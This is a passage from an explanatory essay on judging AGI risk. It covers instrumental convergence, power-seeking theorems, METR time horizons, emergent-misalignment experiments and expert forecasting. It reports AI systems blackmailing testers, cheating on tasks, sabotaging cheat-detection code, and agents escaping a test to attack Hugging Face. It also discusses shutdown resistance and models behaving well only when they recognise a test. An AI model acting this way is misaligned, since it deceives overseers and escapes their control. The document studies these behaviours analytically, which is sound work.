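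People also disagree about which assumption is conservative. When the physicist Leo Szilard wanted to keep the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret, Enrico Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Ord has seen the same confusion over AI, where developers think the conservative assumption is slow progress and safety experts think it is fast progress.

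### Whether there is a theory of AGI

Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about AGI*, contrasts AGI with the Apollo programme. Apollo's engineers had theories of gravity and rocketry, so they knew how far they had to go and could predict the effect of making the rocket 25% bigger. Nobody has a comparable theory of what general intelligence is, or of why large language models work so well. Evans says people can see AI progressing but don't know how far it is from AGI.

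People more often compare AGI to nuclear fission. Evans remarks that if the comparison held, everyone would know what to expect. People did know what to expect from fission by the time anyone built a bomb, but not at first. Evans quotes a P. G. Wodehouse novel from 1934 whose narrator worries that the people trying to split the atom "haven't the foggiest as to what will happen". That year Fermi's team was splitting uranium atoms without realising it. They thought they had made new, heavier elements, and in 1938 Fermi won a Nobel Prize for the work. Otto Hahn discovered fission that December, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks, and by late April 1939 a French team had shown that each fission released enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going.

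AI researchers may be in the position of Fermi's team in 1934, able to produce an effect that they can't yet explain. Without a theory, they can't calculate whether AGI would be dangerous or safe. The lack of a theory is no reason to feel safe, and it would hardly have reassured Compton when he worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

### The argument from instrumental convergence

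A more modest theory does exist, about what almost any system with a goal has reason to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, relies on instrumental convergence to argue that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. The reasoning in MIRI's *The Problem* can be set out in steps:

1. A superintelligence will be goal-directed, and some of its goals will be long-term.
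2. For almost any result, a system is more likely to bring it about if it stays on, keeps the same goal and controls more resources.
3. A superintelligence will be able to work this out and act on it.
4. So a superintelligence will tend to resist attempts to switch it off or change its goal, and will tend to acquire resources.

For the first step, MIRI points out that companies want AI that can complete long and difficult projects. Plans for such projects keep going wrong, so only a system that persistently finds another way can finish them. This seems right, but a long project can still have an end date. If the translator's AI has to deliver a 900-page manual by Friday, it has a reason to avoid being shut down on Wednesday but not on Saturday. The step is more convincing for a goal with no end date, such as keeping a company profitable.

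The second step, which is central to the argument, doesn't assume that machines fear death. MIRI imagines an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person who blocks the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. So is anyone who tries to give the AI a different goal, because the ball would then be less likely to reach the top. People can check this step by reasoning, without building anything, and can also find exceptions, such as a system whose main goal is to switch off when told to.

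The third step follows fairly easily from the meaning of "superintelligence" if it claims only that a system could work out what would help, but not if it claims that the system would act on the result. A system might recognise that resisting a shutdown would help it achieve its goal and still not resist, if that goal included rules about how to behave.

Even if all the steps are true, they don't show that people would suffer. MIRI accepts that stubborn pursuit of a goal is good if the goal is good. To conclude that extinction is likely, MIRI also needs to show that developers will probably give a superintelligence the wrong goals and that nobody will be able to correct those goals later. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% if governments don't act aggressively, and nearly all of the support for a figure that high has to come from these two claims.

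### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that make the second step precise. A small example shows how they work. Suppose a machine can end up in one of five final states. In one of them it is off, and it can reach any of the other four only by staying on. Its goal is a ranking of the five states from best to worst. There are 120 possible rankings, and "off" comes first in 24 of them. So for the other 96 rankings, or 80%, the machine's best plan is to stay on. If staying on leads to $n$ possible final states instead of four, the share is

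$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With 99 states it is 99%. Turner and colleagues proved a similar result for a wide class of idealised decision problems. If one choice keeps more options open than another, in a sense they define exactly, the best plan for most goals makes that choice. "Most" here means that if someone takes any goal and shuffles which outcomes it values, at least half of the shuffled versions favour the choice with more options.

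This shows that people haven't simply projected the value of staying on onto machines from their own fear of death or from films. But the theorems only count goals; they don't establish which ones a real system will have. Developers don't choose a ranking at random, and they might deliberately aim for one of the 24 that put "off" first. To conclude that 80% of trained machines would avoid shutdown, a person would have to assume that training is equally likely to produce any ranking, which the theorems don't establish.

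The results also concern the best possible plan for a machine that understands its situation perfectly, whereas a trained system may not act optimally. Turner later extended them to many decision-makers that don't choose optimally, which makes this limit less serious. Another limit is that the goals in the example rank only final states. A machine could instead care about how it gets there, and prefer any course of events in which it obeys instructions to any in which it doesn't. The counting argument wouldn't apply to that machine in the same way. Finally, seeking power in this sense means keeping options open, which can be harmless, as when a student chooses a broad degree because she can't decide on a career.

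### Parables and evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, think the case for catastrophe has hardly any support. They have a stake in the matter, since their critics say Mechanize's work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they respond to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. In the chapter that explains why AI will have the wrong goals, the founders count about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 on an imaginary company with an AI called Mink, and they find effectively no research on how real systems behave.

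Barnett and colleagues agree that demanding evidence from an actual superintelligence would be unreasonable, so they ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about earlier systems. Every day millions of people use AI in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is weak evidence, because developers kept training the systems until they acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would make anybody look guilty. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

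The cookie example works against someone who infers that AI is secretly hostile, but less well against someone who says only that friendly behaviour doesn't settle the question. People know a lot about the colleague and about why humans bake, so they can be confident she means well. They know much less about a new kind of system whose makers selected it for seeming friendly. If AI would act friendly now whether or not a more powerful version would be dangerous, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the friendly behaviour supports neither trust nor suspicion.

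A commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum post replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. A conclusion that follows from true premises needs no precedent. In 1942, for example, physicists didn't need one to investigate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

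But they did have experimental support for most of their premises. The second step of the argument from instrumental convergence needs little such support, but the claim that developers will give a superintelligence the wrong goals needs a great deal. That claim is about what training does to a real system, which nobody can settle by logic. Evans also warns that defining AGI as a being that could break out of any controls assumes the danger instead of showing it. He compares this to the medieval theologian Anselm's attempt to prove that God exists from the definition of God.

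Yudkowsky's side makes some predictions that could turn out false. MIRI says that the first systems to try deceiving their testers will be bad at it, and cites tests from 2024 in which AI schemed incompetently. If systems had kept improving and researchers had never caught one deceiving anyone, the theory would have lost support. Experiments on present systems can test this prediction and others like it.

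Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares interpret the evidence in the book's online appendix, which includes AI systems that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks and flattered their users. Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases are what one would expect if AI had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all three behaviors are thoroughly human. That is a fair criticism of the word "alien", but it doesn't show that such systems would be safe. As another commenter pointed out, a person with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous if he became superintelligent. Staying switched on and controlling resources are useful for human goals too.

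The essay came out in November 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The attack is some evidence for MIRI's account of systems that treat restrictions as obstacles, but much weaker evidence about a superintelligence's ultimate goals.

### How to test an analogy

Locke's king of Siam had never seen ice, but he could have reached the idea by analogy with coconut oil, which is liquid on a hot day and sets hard on a cool night. If he had learned that the oil hardens because it loses heat, he could have asked whether water might do the same somewhere much colder. The analogy is good because the same cause hardens both. Comparing water to wine because people drink both would not have helped him, since being drinkable has nothing to do with freezing.

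Anyone drawing an analogy to AGI should apply the same test, by naming the causal mechanism behind the result in the familiar case and checking whether it would operate in the new one. This also gives people who disagree about reference classes something more specific to argue about.

| Analogy | Shared feature | Difference | Conclusion it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection producing humans | A process that rewards results builds a mind | Selection acts on genes, while training adjusts the network itself | Developers may not get the goals they train for |
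| Nuclear fission | A process might feed itself past a threshold | Physicists could measure whether they would pass it | A quiet period could end suddenly |
| The industrial revolution | Machines take over paid work | Steam engines had no goals and couldn't do most of the new jobs | Painful adjustment, then large gains |

MIRI uses natural selection to argue that training tends to produce the wrong goals. Selection favoured people who had many surviving descendants, but it didn't make them want that above all else. It gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, which led to good nutrition until people invented junk food. This happens because a process that selects only for outward results can produce any inner goal that gives those results at the time. When circumstances change, pursuing that goal may no longer produce the same results.

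Barnett and colleagues think the mechanism works very differently in AI. Natural selection can change a brain only through its genes, which don't record what a person learns during her life. AI companies train their systems by gradient descent, which directly adjusts all the numbers in the network that determine its behaviour. Barnett and colleagues think this is closer to how a child learns. A child who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably come to think so too.

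This difference is real and should make a trained system's goals easier to predict than evolution's results were. It doesn't remove the mechanism, because training still selects for what a system does, not why it does it. The comparison with a child is also an analogy and has to pass the same test. A child may pick up her parents' morals partly because she was born with a strong desire for their approval, which a network may lack. Natural selection shows that a mind can end up with goals other than the ones its training rewarded. But it is a single case, produced by a cruder process, so it can't show that this is almost certain to happen.

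In a nuclear chain reaction, if each fission causes 1.1 more on average, one fission leads to nearly 14,000 in the hundredth generation. If each causes 0.9, a million fissions dwindle to about 27. A small difference around the threshold of 1 therefore decides whether there is an explosion. MIRI expects a similar feedback loop once AI can improve AI, with each improvement speeding up the next. That may well happen, but nobody has an equivalent of the neutron count to predict whether progress will speed up or slow down. It could slow down if new ideas get harder to find, or if research has to wait for chips and experiments.

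The history of the atomic bomb can still suggest what to look out for. Ord advises treating it as a traveller's account of a nearby land, not as a map. He notes that the physicists were racing to build a weapon during a world war, while AI isn't a weapon and companies are doing much of the work.

The analogy with the industrial revolution supports a more hopeful conclusion. Evans expects AI to become more software and more automation, which over 200 years has caused plenty of pain but has mostly been very good for humanity. Machines made goods cheaper, and displaced workers could often move to work that machines couldn't do. AGI would probably make goods cheaper too, but it might not leave displaced workers with other jobs, because an AGI can by definition do most cognitive work, including most of the new cognitive jobs. The translator moved from translating to correcting a machine's drafts,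 but an AGI could do that correcting too. The analogy also doesn't help with the question of control, because industrial machines had no goals that could give them a reason to resist being turned off.

Barnett and colleagues also compare AI to cars, planes and electricity, which engineers made much safer by building one version after another and fixing whatever went wrong. They think this process is already working for AI, because language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They expect a long middle stage in which AI, like Microsoft, is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but unable to take over the world. The process depends on failures that people can notice and survive. Yudkowsky and Soares believe it will stop working once an AI is powerful enough to take over, because nobody would get to build the next version. Engineers can find faults in time if weaker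 systems share them with stronger ones, but a fault that appears only when a system is strong enough to get away with misbehaving would not show up in any earlier version.

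## What measurements and experiments on present systems show

Engineers who worry about a fault in future AI can start by looking for it in present AI. They can measure how quickly AI is improving and extend the trend, deliberately train a fault into a model to study its effects, or investigate an accident. But every result comes from a system that exists now, so the translator's brother has to ask whether it transfers to later and more capable systems, just as he does with his sister's three years of experience.

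### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, the nonprofit whose trial showed that developers misjudged how much time AI saved them, is better known for a chart of the tasks that AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure behind the chart, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

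METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses estimates. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the curve has roughly this form:

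$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length $t$ at which its probability of success is one half, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer.

If a model has a horizon of 16 hours and $\beta$ is 1, it has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 4 hours and a one in three chance of completing one that takes 32 hours. It would have a 99% chance only on tasks that take a person about 10 minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, so nobody knows whether the curve holds that far.

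Gary Marcus, one of the critics who answered the *Nature* article, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the key problem with this kind of AI is reliability, which a 50% success rate doesn't address. He has a point, since a translator who got half of their contracts wrong would soon lose their clients. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates.

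People also misread the chart. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for 16 hours. It also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every 16-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

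METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and the first four rows below use those estimates. METR corrected a calculation error in March 2026, so its current values differ somewhat from the ones shown.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
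| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | unreliable |

### Extending the trend

To extend the trend, a person needs a starting horizon $H_0$ and a doubling time $d$. After a further time $T$, the horizon will be

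$$H = H_0 \times 2^{T/d}$$

In METR's January 2026 figures, the time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, the slower rate gives 19 hours after one year and 71 after two, which is less than two working weeks. The faster rate gives 92 hours after one year and about 1,570 after two, or more than nine months of full-time work.

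Both projections use the same data and formula. They differ only in which past period is taken as typical, so anyone who extends a trend is also choosing a reference class.

A new measurement may be too imprecise to show which rate is right. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, when the slower rate implied about 7 hours and the faster one nearly 10. METR estimated 12, but Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the range around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both predictions. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

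The range is wide because METR had almost run out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model fails in order to put an upper limit on its ability. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

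Errors in the human times can also distort the results. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says that correcting for these errors might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and could also change the doubling time.

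Some models also cheat, for example by exploiting a bug to find out what answer a task expects. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an updated assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

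### Tidy tasks and messy work

The judgement tasks matter because METR's earlier tasks were tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR itself acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no task involves dealing with anyone else, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. Witkin concludes that people can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace workers or endanger them.

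Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says that horizons are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at its screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, so passing Wozniak's test was still some way off.

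Companies have begun to publish figures on how well AI does real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents completed its own research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

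The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such data show that the famous charts are badly misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the project well might be up to ten times faster, but even that difference doesn't explain the whole gap.

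Naam's figures are good evidence that the chart doesn't describe what AI can do in an office. They are weaker evidence that progress has stalled, since OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Naam argues that the gap between benchmark results and real work is growing rather than staying constant, but bases this on a few months of data from one company.

Even an accurate time horizon measures only ability. Someone who knew that AI would complete nine-month projects in 2028 still wouldn't know whether it would follow instructions while doing so.

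### Training a model on bad code

AI researchers sometimes create a fault in a model on purpose to learn about its behaviour. They call such a model a "model organism", a term borrowed from medical researchers, who similarly breed mice with a disease.

The best-known example is *Emergent Misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They further trained GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, on 6,000 examples of programming help. In each one, a user asks for code and receives code with a security flaw that nobody mentions. The examples contained nothing about politics, people or AI.

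The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they clashed badly with what its developers and users would want. For instance, it recommended dangerous activities to bored users and claimed that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

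They compared this model with several others. One trained on secure code behaved normally. So did one trained on the same flawed code after they changed the users' requests, so that each user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect. It seems to matter whether the training examples show someone being harmed without knowing it.

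In another version, the model wrote insecure code only if the request contained a certain word. It later gave misaligned answers about half the time when the researchers used the word, and less than 0.1% of the time when they didn't. If the translator had used that model for three years without typing the word, she would probably have found it pleasant to work with.

Before publishing these findings, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible outcomes that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. The survey was informal, and surprising results are more likely to attract attention. Still, the respondents thought about AI for a living, and neither their theories nor their daily use of such models had led them to expect these results. That is a reason to be cautious about confident claims, whether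 hopeful or gloomy, about what training will do to a more capable system.

Other teams soon found the same effect. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They found the effect in models from three companies, including one model that is tiny by current standards, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

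A team at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside affected models that is associated with morally dubious characters in the text the models had learned from. Bad training examples seem to strengthen this pattern, so that a model imitates the whole character and not just the bad code. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to make a model behave well again.

These experiments can establish a cause, because the researchers compare models that differ only in the change being tested. The experiments can't show how often the fault would arise by itself. Mice bred to get tumours are useful for studying tumours, but counting them wouldn't show how common tumours are in wild mice.

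Late in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic narrowed this gap. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training where cheating was possible. Once it had learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in unrelated ways. In 12% of trials it sabotaged code meant to help researchers detect cheating. When the team told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, most of the other misbehaviour disappeared, much as it had with Betley's class on computer security.

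### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody set out to produce this incident, and OpenAI and METR published reports on it in August. According to METR, about 700 of some 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation joined the attack, apparently with the main aim of finding out how the test's scoring worked.

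A single such case refutes the claim that AI would never break out of a test. It also shows that agents can coordinate when their developers believe the agents are separated, which a researcher testing one agent at a time could easily miss. OpenAI says its safety research grew significantly faster after the incident.

But one accident is a poor basis for estimating how often agents break out. That would require knowing how many similar tests ended without a breakout, and companies rarely publish reports about those. There was also no comparison group, so it is hard to tell which features of the test or the agents caused the breakout.

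Several explanations fit what happened. Someone who accepts the argument from instrumental convergence would expect capable systems to treat a barrier as one more obstacle to overcome. Someone else might say that the agents pursued high scores by any means available because developers had rewarded them for high scores. If the second explanation is right, agents should cause less trouble in ordinary work that isn't scored, so researchers could compare the two explanations by observing agents there.

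### The argument that present AI provides almost no data

All of this evidence comes from systems that may not resemble the ones people are worried about. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay from December 2023, takes that thought as far as it will go. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Warnings about AGI concern systems that can model the world, plan in secret and act on their plans, as people can.
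2. Researchers who think language models are safe argue that these models can't do this.
3. If they are right, language models aren't the kind of system that the warnings concern.
4. So the safety of language models is almost no evidence about the safety of AGI.

The writer compares language models to gorillas, which are clever, though nobody would study their brains to learn how to win a moral debate with a human. Similarly, nobody in 2000 could have learned how ChatGPT would work by studying the computer-controlled enemies in a video game, though people call both AI.

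The essay also describes a hypothetical researcher who correctly concludes that present systems are safe. She later finds a small change that removes one of their limitations, but doesn't notice that her conclusion depended on that limitation, so she continues to believe that AI is safe when she no longer has a reason to. This is a danger with any safety result, whether or not the rest of the argument is right.

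If the argument works, it also applies to frightening results. Emergent misalignment and the attack on Hugging Face would be almost no evidence about AGI either, so a person who dismisses the translator's quiet years for this reason can't cite those results as evidence of danger. The essay is consistent because its case for fear is based on humans, the only existing systems the writer considers similar enough to AGI.

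A commenter on the essay objected that its title was overstated. He agreed that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots isn't much evidence about more powerful systems, but he thought researchers could learn a good deal from careful experiments that deliberately create a fault. He added that AI could transform the world without being cleverer than people, since systems with human abilities that worked a hundred times faster would be enough. If so, the first systems that matter may be fairly close to present ones, and experimental results wouldn't have to transfer very far. The writer conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate, but maintained that applying the limits of present AI to AGI is a bold step with little evidence behind it.

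In 2023, the essay's writer predicted that language models would remain basically safe however large they grew. Since then, agents built on such models have attacked a company. The writer could answer that the prediction applied only while developers kept the training methods of the time, and that they have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. That seems a fair defence, but it means that present systems have become more like the systems the warnings are about, so data from them is more relevant than data from the chatbots of 2023.

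### Why some results may carry over

A finding that depends on how a model was trained has a good chance of holding for the next model, because companies usually build each new model by similar methods. They still train a large neural network on an enormous amount of text and then adjust it with feedback and rewards.

Some regularities have held across several generations of models. METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, even though the earliest models could barely write a paragraph and recent ones can complete a day's programming. Emergent misalignment appeared in models of very different sizes from different companies, and Anthropic's team produced something similar with another training method. The suggested mechanism, in which a model imitates a kind of character, would operate in any system that learned from human writing.

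If a finding has a 90% chance of holding for each new generation of models, its chance of holding for five in a row is only $0.9^5$, or 59%. But researchers who repeat the experiment on each new model will learn when the finding fails, so they only have to extrapolate one generation ahead rather than all the way to AGI. This works until the next generation is powerful enough to do irreversible harm.

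Trends can also shift when the process behind them changes. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and so reward correct ones automatically. It warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

AI has also started to help build its successors. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) summarises what METR found during several weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. By October the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is very uncertain. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that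 METR considered most useful.

Anthropic's staff, who probably had more experience of advanced AI than almost anyone else, estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

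### When a system can recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well in the test and differently elsewhere, much as a restaurant whose staff can spot the health inspector will have a clean kitchen whenever she visits. The model needn't intend to deceive anyone, because developers who reward good behaviour in tests may produce a model that behaves well in whatever resembles a test.

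Suppose a dangerous model that couldn't recognise a certain test would fail it half the time, while a safe model would fail 1% of the time. Each pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 50/99, or about a half, and ten independent passes reduce them by a factor of more than 900. Now suppose the dangerous model recognises the test 90% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It will pass 95% of the time, so each pass multiplies the odds by only 95/99, and ten passes reduce them by about a third. Even that estimate is optimistic, because a model that recognises one version of a test will probably recognise the others, so the passes wouldn't be independent.

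A failure would still be informative, because in this example it multiplies the odds of danger by 5, while a pass barely changes them. A model that recognises a test may also still behave badly in it, since GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time.

### What would change confidence in transfer

Some of the best evidence would be predictions that researchers write down before a new model exists, such as how often it will give misaligned answers after training on bad code. Suppose such predictions come true 80% of the time if findings transfer to the next generation of models, and 30% if they don't. Three successes in a row would then multiply the odds in favour of transfer by (80/30)<sup>3</sup>, or about 19, while three failures would divide them by about 43. Successes with models from several companies would count for more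 than successes with three versions of one model, because those versions may share a peculiarity.

Explaining why a result occurs also helps, if researchers can check the explanation in newer systems. If they find the same pattern of activity in a new model, and weakening the pattern prevents misaligned answers there too, they have more reason to expect the result to hold than if they had only counted the answers. If the misaligned answers appear without the pattern, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

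A new design should lower confidence, especially if it removes something that earlier results relied on. For example, many safety methods depend on reading a model's written reasoning, and they would probably fail if its successor reasoned mostly in a form nobody could read. Confidence should also fall if models behave differently in ordinary use than in tests, or if the gap between METR's tasks and real work keeps growing. It would be worse if a fault appeared suddenly in a new model after researchers had looked for it in earlier ones and found no trace, because that would show that testing weaker systems doesn't always reveal the faults stronger ones will have.

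## What experts, forecasts and exercises can add

Few people can judge for themselves whether a finding about present AI will hold for AGI, so most have to rely on experts. The translator objects that the experts haven't lived with a superintelligence either, and doesn't see why their guesses should count for more than hers.

The same objection would have applied to the physicists who calculated in 1942 that an atomic bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Experts on AI may also know useful things that the translator doesn't, but she still has to ask which of their opinions rest on that knowledge.

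Some experts would say they have already experienced AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 AI researchers from early October 2026, in which 22.3% said AGI already exists. The pollsters defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Only 5.9% said superintelligence already exists, so few of these researchers could claim to have experienced it.

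### When intuition deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when an expert's intuition is reliable. Klein had studied fire captains who could sense that a house was about to collapse, while Kahneman had spent his career studying the mistakes that confident people make. They were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

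They think skilled intuition is a form of recognition. Nurses in one intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and identified the signs they had been noticing, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. An expert can learn to recognise such signs only under two conditions:

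1. The environment is regular enough to contain reliable signs of what is going on or about to happen.
2. The expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those signs.

A stock picker fails the first condition, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. A fire captain may fail the second in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding, because he has had no chance to learn how such a fire behaves.

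An expert's confidence doesn't show whether she meets these conditions. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together rather than on how good it is, which may be one reason detailed stories about AGI are so persuasive.

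How well AGI forecasters meet the conditions depends on what they are forecasting. Companies release new models every few months, and the time horizons that METR measures have grown fairly steadily, so someone who predicts the next model's test scores gets frequent feedback in a fairly regular environment. But nobody has had feedback on a prediction about what a superintelligence would do to the world, and its effects may not be regular enough for anyone to learn to predict.

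Kahneman and Klein are pessimistic about long-term forecasts in general. They cite a large study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at predicting long-term political events. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible, and ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

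That may be too pessimistic about some questions. Nobody in 1900 could have foreseen Hitler, but a forecaster might have foreseen that armies would use aeroplanes if engineers could build them. And the two conditions apply to intuition, not to calculations that other people can check. But most arguments about AGI contain at least one step that nobody can calculate, such as how likely developers are to give a superintelligence the wrong goals, and experts have to rely on judgement for that step.

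### Building AI and predicting its effects

Professionals are often expert in only part of their work, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". For example, an auditor who is very good at checking what customers owe a company may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

An engineer who trains language models may similarly be able to judge how much better the next one will be at programming, but she has had no comparable practice at predicting whether employers will dismiss people, whether a parliament will pass a law in time, or how voters will react. An economist may know more about the employers but very little about the models. The translator may be a better judge than either of them of whether translation agencies will pass their savings on to clients. Estimating the danger from AGI requires knowing both what the system is likely to do and how people and institutions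 are likely to respond, and few experts have had practice in both.

GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists in assessing AI's risks, from 37 countries, about 24 categories of risk. The experts thought 18 of the 24 were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if developers and governments carry on as they are. They thought the number would fall to five with reasonable, cost-effective precautions.

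A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. A costly enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone, so these figures are a poor guide to the risk of extinction. The categories also overlap, and the researchers warn against adding the probabilities.

One of the researchers, Neil Thompson, rightly says that people would consider risks this high intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. But engineers in those industries can estimate risks from decades of accident records, while the AI experts had to rely much more on judgement. People who worry about AI are also probably more likely to make a career of studying its risks.

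### How much the wording matters

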